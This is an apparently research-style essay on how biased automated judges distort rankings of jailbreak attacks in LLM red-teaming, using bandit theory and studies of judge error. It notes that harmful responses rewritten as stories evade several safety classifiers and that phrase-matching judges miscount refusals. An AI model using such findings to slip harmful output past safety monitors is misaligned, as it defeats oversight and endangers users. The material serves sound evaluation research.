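In the three-strategy example, B leads A, the reference, by an observed 7.5 points, with λ_0 = 0.85 and η = 0.20. B's true lead is between −15 and +32 points, so the tester can't tell which attack is better. The sign of the true gap is certain only if the observed gap is larger than η. The interval accounts only for judge error, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

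Small differences in the judge's error rates can reverse the measured order of two options when the true gap between them is small. In Schultzberg's example, a new version is truly 2 points better than the old one, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's outputs. The measured change is then a decline of 0.25 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.2.

### Why errors differ by attack

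A judge can have different error rates on two attacks even if it treats similar responses alike, because attacks fail in different ways. One attack may mostly produce refusals, while another produces garbled or off-topic text. The judge's specificity on an attack is its average specificity across these kinds of failure, weighted by how often each occurs.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) used human labels to measure judge errors separately for several kinds of response. The crudest judge tested counts a response as a success unless it starts with a stock refusal phrase. It wrongly passed 6% of generic refusals and 100% of incoherent responses. This judge would have a specificity of 94% on an attack whose failures are all generic refusals, but 47% if half the failures were incoherent and the rest were generic refusals.

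Phrase matching also fails when a model refuses without using a stock phrase. In one example, a model asked to advertise laundry detergent to children as food instead warned parents of the danger, and the judge counted this as a successful attack. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared a phrase-matching judge with three language-model judges. The phrase-matching judge reported higher success rates for every attack strategy, and its agreement with the others was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.07 to 0.13 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

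Language-model judges can mistake a cooperative tone for compliance. Davis and colleagues describe a model that was asked about secretly mining cryptocurrency on hacked devices. It replied "Certainly" and then explained how to investigate a compromised wallet. That answer doesn't help the attacker, but the judge marked the attack as successful. Judges will make this error more often on attacks that make a model sound willing without making it useful to the attacker.

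Many attacks also rewrite the request. A judge that sees only the rewritten version may reward a good answer to a harmless question or miss real harm because it appears in a story. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the judge the original request as context. The judge also tries to decode encoded responses before scoring them. The results still exclude one of the twelve attacks because of a limitation in the judge.

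Style alone can change a judge's error rate. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human annotators labelled the new versions almost exactly as before. But on the stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%, while ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. LLaMA Guard missed no more than before, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

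These shifts are large enough to reorder attacks. The HarmBench judge also raised fewer false alarms on stories, 14% instead of 22%. If two attacks each truly work half the time, the one that produces responses in the original style would therefore score 55%, and the one that produces stories would score 39%. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses.

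### Judge error measured attack by attack

The most direct evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which covers five attack methods, including plain harmful requests, and four open-weight target models. Human annotators labelled 6,642 responses, and the study tested four existing judges against these labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy depended on both the attack and the target. On plain requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B, compared with 50% for guessing. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

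In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest measured success rate, but it fell to last place when the study multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its marked successes that humans had confirmed. This is probably because Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each one gives the judge another chance to mark a failure as a success. If its errors were independent, even a judge with 99% specificity would have a 63% chance of making this mistake at least once in 100 failed attempts.

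The same adjustment would restore the correct order in the three-strategy example, giving 27% for A, 18% for B and 4.5% for C. It removes false alarms but does not add back real successes that the judge missed, so it could still misrank attacks if the judge's sensitivity differs between them.

The accuracy figures probably exaggerate how badly these judges would do in an ordinary campaign. Annotators labelled only responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. For the same reason, the study can't show how often judges miss real successes. The overall rate of false alarms is also unclear, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives the harmful share as 78%.

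Davis and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran four attacks against one small model and asked three different language models the same yes-or-no question about whether each response complied with the request. These are the success rates that each judge reported:

| Attack | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8% | 68% | 84% |
| PAP | 0% | 2% | 64% |
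| I-GCG | 6% | 10% | 88% |
| SlotGCG | 4% | 12% | 78% |

PAIR ranks first under two of the three judges, and I-GCG ranks first under the third. But the attacks also used the judge's feedback while they ran, so each column comes from a separate run. Some of the variation between columns may come from the attacks rather than from the final verdicts.

The MLCommons benchmark, from an industry consortium, has a much more elaborate judge, but on 859 human-labelled responses it still missed 16.4% of the violations and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable responses. These error rates give a J of 0.46, which would multiply the number of trials needed by almost five.

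Those error rates can't have applied to the benchmark, though. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses even for an attack that never worked, but it flagged only 18.65% of all responses to attacks. Its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower, probably because the benchmark contained more responses that were easy to judge. A tester therefore can't assume that error rates measured on one set of responses will hold for another, or that an average over many attacks will hold for each of them.

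Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's error may vary between attacks. Schultzberg's interval helps identify which of their comparisons could hold despite that variation. Role-play and template attacks had a measured success rate of 35.7%, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and two other categories each scored between 12.0% and 14.9%. The judge's sensitivity or specificity would have to differ by more than 20 points between the categories to reverse that order. But attacks that wrap the request in a structured format scored 32.8%, and a difference of 3 points in the judge's error rates could put them first.

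Crayton's data suggest that differences of several points are realistic. The study asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then pressed them with different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer recorded whether the models made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive verdicts that are correct, was a respectable 0.916, but its false alarms ranged from 1 in 38 under one prompt to 7 in 21 under another. With samples this small, that variation could be due to chance.

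A comparison on 300 matched cases is more convincing. Telling the model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points when measured by the scorer, but by 2.3 points when measured by the reference labels. The scorer therefore overstated the increase by 7 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8). All three comparisons in this test had the same direction under both measures. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study measured disagreement between two automated raters, not error against human experts.

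A changed ranking doesn't prove that a judge is biased. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine AI systems with a ranking from human votes. Of the 36 pairs of systems, two judges ordered 2 differently from the humans, two ordered 6 differently, and one ordered 15 differently. Random errors at the same rate could have produced all of these results, and such errors would average out over more trials.

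Better judges should reduce the problem. Most of the judges in these studies are small or several years old, and Xu and colleagues found that the preference for elaborate answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. But they tested general question answering, where nobody was trying to produce strange outputs.

### Predicting true gaps from judged gaps

Testers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, one response at a time. Schultzberg argues that this is the wrong test for choosing between two options, and explains why using a distinction from medical statistics. Clinical trials often measure a *surrogate*, such as tumour size, because the outcome that matters, such as survival, takes years to observe.

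A surrogate can be valid in two senses. *Unit-level surrogacy* means that once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the treatment doesn't help them predict the outcome. *Trial-level surrogacy* means that across many trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Schultzberg proves that neither implies the other. A surrogate could fully account for the outcome within every trial, yet high values could be good in some trials and bad in others. A treatment could also raise the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount through separate routes, in which case one effect would predict the other perfectly without unit-level surrogacy.

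A red-teamer who wants trial-level evidence needs a collection of past comparisons between attacks, with the judge's gap and the experts' gap for each. Those comparisons also have to resemble the one the red-teamer plans to make next. Schultzberg constructs two groups of product changes in which the evaluation predicts nothing within either group, yet explains 81% of the variation when the groups are pooled, because one group does better on both measures. A tester could be misled in the same way by validating a judge on a mixture of hopeless and very strong attacks. Judged and true success rates would be closely correlated, but the correlation would be little evidence that the judge can rank the few strongest attacks correctly.

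Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, the effect on the rating explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The weak relationship isn't surprising, because clear headlines don't necessarily attract more clicks. But the ratings were precise, so a team that checked only their precision would not have learned that they were a poor guide to clicks.

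In the most extreme failure, the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values correlate with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, and certain drugs suppressed them, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

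The three-strategy example has the same pattern. Switching from A to B raises the share of marked responses from 30.5% to 38%. Within each strategy, marked responses are far more likely to be harmful than unmarked ones (89% against 4% for A, and 47% against 3% for B). Yet the switch lowers the true success rate from 30% to 20%. Unit-level surrogacy fails because a marked response is nearly twice as likely to be harmful if it came from A rather than B.

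The medical problem is harder in one respect, because a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient by another route. Researchers therefore have to understand the drug's other effects. A judge's verdict comes after the response and doesn't affect whether the response is harmful. If the tester draws the requests for each attack at random from the same pool and runs enough trials to rule out chance, only a difference in the judge's error rates between two attacks can reverse their order.

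## When guarantees for the proxy hold for the true objective

A bandit algorithm's error bound applies to the observed means m_i. Whether it also applies to the true success rates θ_i depends on the biases, b_i = m_i − θ_i, and on what the tester knows about them. If the attack with the highest true success rate also has the highest observed mean, every guarantee for the proxy carries over to the true objective. No amount of testing with the proxy can guarantee a better answer than picking an attack at random if the tester knows nothing about the biases.

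Below, attack 1 has the highest true success rate, and Δ_i = θ_1 − θ_i is the true gap between it and attack i.

### A judge that puts the best attack first

The observed gap between attack 1 and attack i is

m_1 − m_i = Δ_i − (b_i − b_1).

Attack 1 therefore has the highest observed mean as long as no other attack's bias exceeds attack 1's by as much as that attack's true mean falls below attack 1's. The judge can underrate a weaker attack by any amount, or overrate every attack by the same amount, without changing which attack has the highest observed mean.

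Identification then succeeds because the judge's verdicts form an ordinary bandit problem with means m_i, and the algorithm's error bound limits the probability of naming any arm except the one with the highest m_i. That arm is attack 1, which is also the best attack under the true objective, so the same bound holds for the true objective.

The proxy gaps determine how many trials this takes. Suppose four strategies truly succeed in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of attempts, and the judge marks 42%, 37%, 33% and 30% as successes. The smallest gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5, so the difficulty measure H2 rises from 200 to 800. The error bound for Successive Rejects then falls below 5% at about 6,070 trials instead of 1,520. Bias can also make the problem easier. If the judge marked 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%, H2 would be 50, and the bound would fall below 5% at about 380 trials.

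A bound on proxy regret also gives a bound on true regret. True regret is the sum over arms of the number of trials times the arm's true gap, and proxy regret is the same sum with proxy gaps. True regret is therefore at most the proxy regret times the largest ratio of an arm's true gap to its proxy gap. In the example with H2 = 800, that ratio is 0.30/0.12 = 2.5, so if proxy regret grows only logarithmically, true regret does as well.

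The tester can't check this condition from the scores, because the condition depends on the true rates. Unless the judge's error rates are the same for every attack, the tester needs a limit on the bias from a source other than the scores.

### A known limit on the bias

Suppose the tester knows that the judge's score for each attack is within ε of the truth, so that b_i lies between −ε and ε. Let attack j be the one with the highest observed mean. Then

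θ_j ≥ m_j − ε ≥ m_1 − ε ≥ θ_1 − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the bias, and the middle step holds because attack j has the highest score. The attack that the judge ranks first is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best. If every other attack trails attack 1 by more than 2ε, the judge correctly ranks attack 1 first.

The margin can't be smaller without further knowledge. Suppose ε = 0.05 and two attacks truly succeed in 30% and 21% of attempts. If the judge underrates the better attack by 5 percentage points and overrates the other by 5, their scores are 25% and 26%. A tester who chooses the higher-scoring attack then loses 9 percentage points of true success rate.

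Sampling error adds to this loss. If the algorithm returns an attack whose observed mean is within s of the highest, its true rate is within 2ε + s of the best. More trials reduce s but not 2ε, so once s is much smaller than 2ε, a tester gains little by collecting more verdicts from the same judge.

Only differences in bias affect the ranking, so a range of biases often gives a tester a tighter bound than a single ε. If all the biases lie between two known values, the loss is at most the difference between those values. For example, suppose the judge has a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.95 on every attack, and no attack truly works more than 30% of the time. Missed successes can lower a score by at most 3 points, and false alarms can raise it by at most 5, so the attack with the highest score is at most 8 points worse than the best attack. This bound requires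 the error rates to hold for each attack separately.

### Screening attacks with a cheap test

A known limit on the bias also lets a tester use the judge for some attacks and experts for others. If an attack scores so far below the leader that even the largest possible bias couldn't explain the gap, the tester can drop it without paying for expert review. *Multi-fidelity bandits* use this idea. They let the tester measure each arm in several ways, called fidelities, which differ in cost and accuracy.

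*Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the tester knows the cost of each fidelity and the largest possible difference, ζ, between its mean and the true mean. For the most accurate fidelity, ζ is zero. In red-teaming, the judge would be the cheap fidelity and expert review the accurate one.

The algorithm keeps two confidence intervals for each arm's true mean, one from expert labels and one from judge scores. The expert interval allows only for sampling error, and the judge interval adds ζ on each side. The algorithm combines them by using the tighter limit at each end. It keeps testing the apparent leader and its strongest challenger, and stops when the leader's lower limit is above the challenger's upper limit.

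The cost depends on how far apart the arms remain after allowing for the worst possible bias. For a rival i, the judge leaves a gap of θ_1 − (m_i + ζ). For the best arm, the gap is (m_1 − ζ) − θ_2, where θ_2 is the second-highest true rate. A fidelity can settle an arm's status only if this gap is positive. Wang and colleagues show that there are problems on which the total cost of any algorithm with error probability δ is at least of the order of

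ln(1/δ) × the sum over all arms of (cost per trial) / (gap)²,

using the cheapest suitable fidelity for each arm.

Suppose a library has 30 attacks. One truly works 40% of the time, another 30%, and the other 28 each work 10% of the time. The judge's scores happen to be accurate, but the tester knows only that they are within 10 percentage points of the truth. An expert label costs 20 times as much as a judge's score. This ratio comes from an example in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which prices a judge's score at $0.01 and a human review at $0.20.

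For each weak attack, the judge leaves a gap of 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, which contributes 1/0.20² = 25 to the sum. Experts see the full gap of 0.30, but they cost 20 times as much, so using them would contribute 20/0.30² ≈ 222. For the two strongest attacks, the judge leaves no gap, so the tester has to use experts, at 20/0.10² = 2,000 each. The total is 4,700, compared with about 10,200 for experts alone. Most of the 4,700 is spent separating the top two attacks. Screening therefore saves most when the library contains many clearly weak attacks, and it doesn't help separate the strongest attacks when they are close.

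The gaps are unknown in advance, so an algorithm must also learn which fidelity is most efficient for each arm. Wang and colleagues offer two procedures for this. One treats the choice of fidelity as a second bandit problem and gradually concentrates on the most efficient fidelity. The other tries every fidelity until it finds one at least half as efficient as the best, then keeps using it. Both require known bounds on the means of the top two arms.

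Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, remove that requirement and prove a stronger lower bound on cost. The bound depends on whichever alternative problem is hardest to rule out, among all those that respect the known limits on bias but have a different best arm. In some problems with two arms and two fidelities, it is higher than the old bound by a factor equal to the ratio of the two prices, which would be 20 in the example. They also give an algorithm whose cost matches the bound as δ approaches zero. In almost all two-arm problems, the best plan uses only one fidelity for each arm. The conference version stated this for any number of arms, but they later found that their proof works only for two.

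Multi-fidelity algorithms can also aim for low regret. Wang and colleagues count the true reward of each chosen arm, whichever fidelity the tester uses to observe it. Their algorithm uses the most accurate test to eliminate arms and the one that uses the least budget to exploit those that remain. In the worst case, its regret grows as the 2/3 power of the budget, and they prove that no algorithm can do better except by logarithmic factors. Worst-case regret in an ordinary bandit problem grows only as the square root of the number of trials.

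All of these savings depend on ζ, which the tester has to obtain from a source other than the judge's scores. If the value used is too small, the algorithm may eliminate the best attack with high confidence.

### Bias that shrinks with effort

Sometimes the bias falls as the tester puts more effort into an arm. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed this case for hyperparameter tuning, the choice of a machine-learning algorithm's settings, such as its step size. Each arm is one setting, and each pull trains a model with that setting a little further. The model's error on held-out data eventually settles. The tester wants the setting with the lowest final error, but can save a great deal of computing time by judging settings on their intermediate errors.

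Let γ(t) bound the difference between any arm's intermediate error after t pulls and its final error, with γ(t) falling to zero as t grows. After t pulls each, two arms' intermediate errors rank them correctly if γ(t) is less than half the gap between their final errors. This is the 2ε margin with ε = γ(t), so the required margin shrinks as training continues.

Jamieson and Talwalkar use Sequential Halving, which they call Successive Halving, and their proof shows why it needs less training than uniform allocation. Suppose 64 arms remain and the algorithm will keep 32. It drops the best arm only if 32 others have intermediate errors at least as low. At least one of those 32 must rank 33rd or worse on final error, so the best arm is kept once γ(t) is less than half the gap between its final error and the 33rd arm's. That gap is usually large, so a few pulls of each arm are enough. The algorithm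 has to separate the best arm from arms with similar final errors only in the later rounds, when few arms share the budget.

Let t_i be the number of pulls after which γ is no more than half the gap between the best arm and the arm ranked i. With n arms, Successive Halving finds the best one if the budget exceeds

2 log₂ n × (the largest value of i(1 + t_i) over i = 2 to n),

with log₂ n rounded up. In the worst case, uniform allocation needs n × t_2, because it trains every arm long enough to separate the top two. Suppose γ(t) = 1/t and the final errors of 64 arms are 1/64, 2/64 and so on up to 1. Uniform allocation needs 8,192 pulls and Successive Halving about 3,100. With 256 arms spaced in the same way, the figures are about 131,000 and 16,400.

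In an experiment with 100 settings of one type of classifier, Successive Halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than uniform allocation or Successive Rejects. Successive Rejects needed about as many training steps as Successive Halving, but it measured the error far more often, and each measurement was slow.

The algorithm doesn't need to know γ, but a tester who doesn't know it can't tell whether the budget was large enough, since an arm that looks poor may still improve later. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without a known rate of convergence, the tester can never confirm that an arm is the best or rule one out. As a fallback, they prove that with a budget of B, the chosen arm's final error exceeds the lowest by at most 2 log₂ n times γ(B/(n log₂ n)), a bound that goes to zero as B grows.

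Ordinary random rewards fit the same framework, because an arm's running average converges to its mean. *Hyperband* (2016), which builds on Successive Halving, uses this to recover the known requirements for best-arm identification, up to logarithmic factors. But with an automated judge, the running average converges to m_i, which differs from θ_i by the judge's bias, so the analysis guarantees only that the algorithm finds the arm with the highest judged success rate.

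The bias can shrink if the judge improves during the campaign. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap source of rewards that becomes more accurate on an arm the more the tester uses it there, such as a simulator or language-model judge that someone calibrates or retrains along the way. The paper assumes a known limit U(n) on the sum of the judge's errors over its first n verdicts on an arm, so the average score is within U(n)/n of the true value, apart from sampling error.

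The average of an attack's verdicts still includes the judge's early errors after the judge has improved. Suppose the judge's bias on its nth verdict for an attack is at most 0.2/√n. The bias on the hundredth verdict is then at most 2 percentage points, but the average of all 100 verdicts can be biased by almost 4 percentage points.

Their algorithm, TACC, decides when to switch from the cheap source to the accurate one. An ordinary multi-fidelity rule switches once the sampling error of the cheap scores is small enough. TACC first checks whether a few more cheap trials would reduce the remaining limit on the bias by a worthwhile amount. It caps the total cost of these extra trials at the cost of one accurate test. Lu and colleagues prove that this helps with arms that the cheap source can almost rule out. If the extra cheap trials finish ruling out such an arm, a fixed number of them replaces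 expensive tests whose number would grow with the logarithm of the budget.

The benefit depends on how fast the judge improves. If an expert label costs 20 times as much as a verdict, TACC allows at most 20 extra verdicts. In the example, going from 100 to 120 verdicts lowers the limit on the bias from 4.0 to about 3.7 points, which would rarely matter. A judge that nobody recalibrates doesn't improve, so its total error grows in proportion to the number of verdicts and the limit on its average error doesn't change.

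### A wrong model of true rewards

Another large body of work, on *misspecified bandits*, covers what happens when an algorithm's assumptions about the rewards are false. Most of it concerns linear bandits, in which each arm has d known features and the algorithm models the arm's mean reward as a weighted sum of those features. A trial of one arm then provides information about similar arms, which greatly reduces the testing needed when there are thousands of arms. The model is misspecified if no set of weights reproduces all the true means.

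Suppose the best possible linear model is still wrong by up to ε for some arms. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, give an algorithm whose regret is of the order of

d√T + ε√d · T,

ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the tester doesn't know ε. Earlier work by Lattimore and co-authors had shown that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and the average loss per trial that it causes falls to zero as T grows. The second is the price of the wrong model. With d = 4 and ε = 0.05, the two terms are about 126 and 100 after 1,000 trials, but 400 and 1,000 after 10,000.

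Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, show how a single arm that violates the linear model can cause this linear growth. An algorithm with regret of order d√T on every truly linear problem can try inferior arms only about √T times in total. If such a problem has about √T arms, the algorithm tries at least one inferior arm only a handful of times, however large T is. If that arm's true reward were instead the highest, the algorithm would still almost never try it, so it would have little chance to detect the difference and would lose a fixed amount on nearly every trial. An ordinary UCB algorithm, which estimates each arm's reward separately without using the features, would find the better arm.

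An algorithm can choose the right arm even when its reward model is badly wrong. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two arms whose true rewards are 20 and 18. The model assumes that the first arm's reward is always three times the second's. Any estimates that fit this assumption are wrong by at least 8.5 for one of the arms, although the true gap between the arms is only 2. But the fitted estimates are positive for any mix of trials, so they always rank the first arm higher, which is correct. If the true rewards were 18 and 20, the estimates would still always rank the first arm higher, even though the second would be better.

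The general condition is that the fitted model must rank the best arm first however the trials are divided among the arms. With d features, it is enough to check the exact fits to each group of d arms with linearly independent features, because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these fits. When the condition holds, LinUCB (the linear version of UCB) and a version of epsilon-greedy with declining exploration both have regret of order √T, however large the model's errors are.

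Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, propose a condition based on the gaps instead. The model's error on each arm must be at most a fraction ρ of that arm's true gap, with ρ below 1. The model must therefore be accurate for arms close to the best but can be far off for poor ones. It still ranks the best arm first, because its error there is zero and its error on any other arm is smaller than that arm's gap. They prove that LinUCB has regret of order √T if ρ is small enough, but the permitted ρ shrinks as T grows. With d = 4, T = 10,000 and the other constants in their formula set to 1, the error can be only about 1% of the gap. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, prove a similar result for a different algorithm, in which the permitted ρ does not shrink as T grows.

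In all of these papers, the algorithm observes the true reward of the arm it tries, plus random noise. Only its model of how rewards vary between arms is wrong, so it can always ignore the model and rely on the rewards it observes. Ghosh and colleagues propose an algorithm that first tests whether the rewards look linear and switches to ordinary UCB if they don't. When a red-teamer uses an automated judge, the algorithm may assume nothing about how attacks are related, but the reward it observes is itself wrong, so it has no better data to use instead.

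A biased proxy can be useful when true rewards are also available. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, pair each true reward with an easily obtained proxy score whose mean they already know. If the score and the reward have correlation ρ, using the proxy can multiply the number of trials needed by about 1 − ρ², however biased the proxy is.

Some of the mathematics carries over to a biased judge. Suppose each attack's bias differs from the best attack's by at most a fraction ρ of that attack's true gap. Every proxy gap is then at least (1 − ρ) times the true gap, so the best attack still ranks first, and H2 rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ)². Because the algorithm treats each attack separately, any ρ below 1 is small enough. With ρ = 0.5 and true rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the three weaker attacks' biases could differ from the best attack's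 by up to 5, 10 and 15 points, and the tester would need at most about four times as many trials.

A linear regret term also appears when the tester knows only that every bias is at most ε. An attack's true gap can exceed its distance from the highest judged mean by at most 2ε, so

true regret ≤ proxy regret + 2εT.

With ε = 0.05, the tester could lose up to 10 successes in every 100 trials, even after proxy regret has almost stopped growing.

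### Unrestricted bias

Ao and colleagues consider a judge whose bias can take any value and vary with the arm and the case. Their application is choosing between customer-service systems, but the setup also fits attacks on an AI model. They prove that no *proxy-only* procedure, meaning one that never uses human audits, can guarantee finding the best arm, however many scores it collects.

The proof constructs two possible worlds in which the judge's scores are identical but the best arm is different. In one such pair, for attacks A and B, the judge catches every real success in both worlds, so its only errors are false alarms.

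| Attack | Judge's success rate in both worlds | True rate in world 1 | Specificity in world 1 | True rate in world 2 | Specificity in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In world 1, all of A's marked successes are real, but 30 of B's 50 marked successes per 100 attempts are false alarms, so A is the better attack. In world 2, half of A's marked successes are false alarms and all of B's are real, so B is better. These rates are the same for every harmful request, so knowing the request doesn't help either.

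Now run any proxy-only algorithm in both worlds.

1. Before the first trial, the algorithm has no data, so it chooses A with the same probability in both worlds.
2. Whichever attack it chooses, the judge marks a success with the same probability in both worlds. The possible records after one trial are therefore equally likely in either world.
3. The algorithm bases its next choice on this record, so the same reasoning applies to the second trial and to every later one, including the decision to stop.
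4. The algorithm therefore names A with the same probability, p, in both worlds. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. These add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

The argument holds for any number of trials, and the worst case gets worse with more attacks. Suppose K worlds have the same scores but a different best attack in each. The probabilities of naming each attack are the same in every world and add up to 1, so the probability of naming the wrong one, averaged over the worlds, is 1 − 1/K. For 30 attacks that is about 97%, the same as picking one at random.

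The theorem still applies if we add a second automated judge, because its verdicts are also proxy scores. We can construct two worlds where the judges' pairs of verdicts are the same but the true outcomes differ.

In the example, the judge's specificity on B has to be 37.5 percentage points lower in one world than in the other. Differences of this size are possible with a crude judge such as phrase matching. A tester with a better judge may have good reason to rule out one of the two worlds, but that reason has to come from knowledge of the judge's errors, because its verdicts are the same in both.

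A known limit ε on the bias makes multi-fidelity bandits possible because it rules out some of the worlds that fit the scores. If the tester knew that every score was within 4 points of the truth, for example, neither world in the table could occur. But when two attacks' judged success rates differ by less than 2ε, either attack could still have the higher true success rate.

Without such a limit, the tester needs true labels, because only audits provide information about b_i. PP-LUCB, an algorithm by Ao and colleagues, combines audits with the judge's scores.

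The two worlds also separate true regret from proxy regret. In world 1, B has the higher score, so an algorithm with low proxy regret chooses B on almost every trial. Each of those trials loses 0.20 true successes compared with A. The proxy gap is 0.10, so the expected number of trials of A is the proxy regret divided by 0.10, and

true regret = 0.20 × (T − proxy regret / 0.10).

If proxy regret grows more slowly than the number of trials T, true regret must grow in proportion to T. For UCB with α = 4, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound limits proxy regret to about 920 after 100,000 trials, so true regret is at least 18,100. After a million trials, proxy regret is at most about 1,110 and true regret is at least 197,800.

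Another proxy-only algorithm could do better in world 1 by choosing A more often, but its expected number of trials of A must be the same in both worlds, so it would do worse in world 2, where each trial of A loses 0.30 true successes. Giving A 40% of the trials minimizes the larger of the two losses, with a loss of 0.12 true successes per trial in either world. Every proxy-only algorithm therefore has a true regret of at least 0.12T in one of the two worlds.

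## How more testing can select a worse attack

If the judge ranks the wrong attack first, more testing makes the tester more likely to choose it. The tester can therefore end up with a worse attack from a large budget than from a small one. How much worse depends on the kind of error the judge makes and on whether anyone changes the attacks in response to their scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail:

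- *Regressional*: an option with a very high score probably has a favourable error as well as a high true value, so choosing by score also selects for error.
- *Extremal*: the highest scores come from unusual options, where the score and the goal are related differently than in the ordinary cases.
- *Causal*: someone changes a feature that used to accompany the goal, which raises the score without helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative.
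- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own aims responds to the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

A bandit algorithm with a fixed list of attacks only selects among them, so it can cause regressional and extremal failures. Causal and adversarial failures require a person or a learning system to change the attacks. This change can happen before the campaign starts, for example if an attack's developers tuned it against an automated judge.

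These categories don't separate random error from bias. For a tester with a fixed list of attacks, whether a larger budget helps depends on that difference.

### The winner's curse

Even with a perfect judge, the highest measured success rate is usually above that attack's true rate. Suppose four attacks each have a true success rate of 30%. After 10 trials of each, the highest of the four measured rates is 45% on average. After 100 trials it is about 35%, and after 1,000 it is 31.5%. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

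The curse grows slowly with the number of options. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies searches in which a cheap model screens candidates for an expensive experiment. If the model's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the candidate chosen from N options has a score that is too high by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. This bound is 3.7σ for 30 candidates and 5.3σ for 1,000.

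When the error is sampling noise, σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so a hundred times as many trials cut the inflation to a tenth. The judge's bias also varies between attacks, and choosing the highest score favours attacks with a large positive bias in the same way. More trials don't reduce the inflation from bias.

If the judge is perfect and every attack gets the same number of trials, the attack with the highest score is still the best guess at which attack is strongest, even if its score is inflated.

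### True success as the budget grows

In the three-strategy example, A, B and C truly succeed in 30%, 20% and 5% of attempts, but the judge marks 30.5%, 38% and 9.25% as successes. B scores highest because the judge counts a quarter of B's failures as successes. Suppose the tester runs the same number of trials of each strategy and picks the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

| Trials of each | A chosen | B chosen | C chosen | True success rate of the choice | Winner's average score |
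|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 18.3% | none |
| 1 | 36.7% | 43.8% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 37.7% | 56.3% | 6.0% | 22.9% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 35.5% | 62.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 22.1% | 39.2% |
| 100 | 13.1% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 38.0% |

The rows for up to 10 trials use exact binomial probabilities. The later rows use a normal approximation and ignore C, which almost never wins by then.

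The true success rate of the choice rises at first and then falls, because testing does two things at different speeds. Writing P(A) and P(C) for the chances of choosing A and C, the expected true rate is

0.20 + 0.10 × P(A) − 0.15 × P(C).

C's score is far below the others, so a few trials are enough to rule it out. Between 0 and 10 trials, the chance of choosing C falls from 33% to 2%, which adds 4.7 percentage points. The scores of A and B are much closer, so it takes more trials to show that the judge scores B higher. After 10 trials, avoiding C can add little more, and each further trial makes the tester less likely to choose A, which eventually subtracts 3.5 points.

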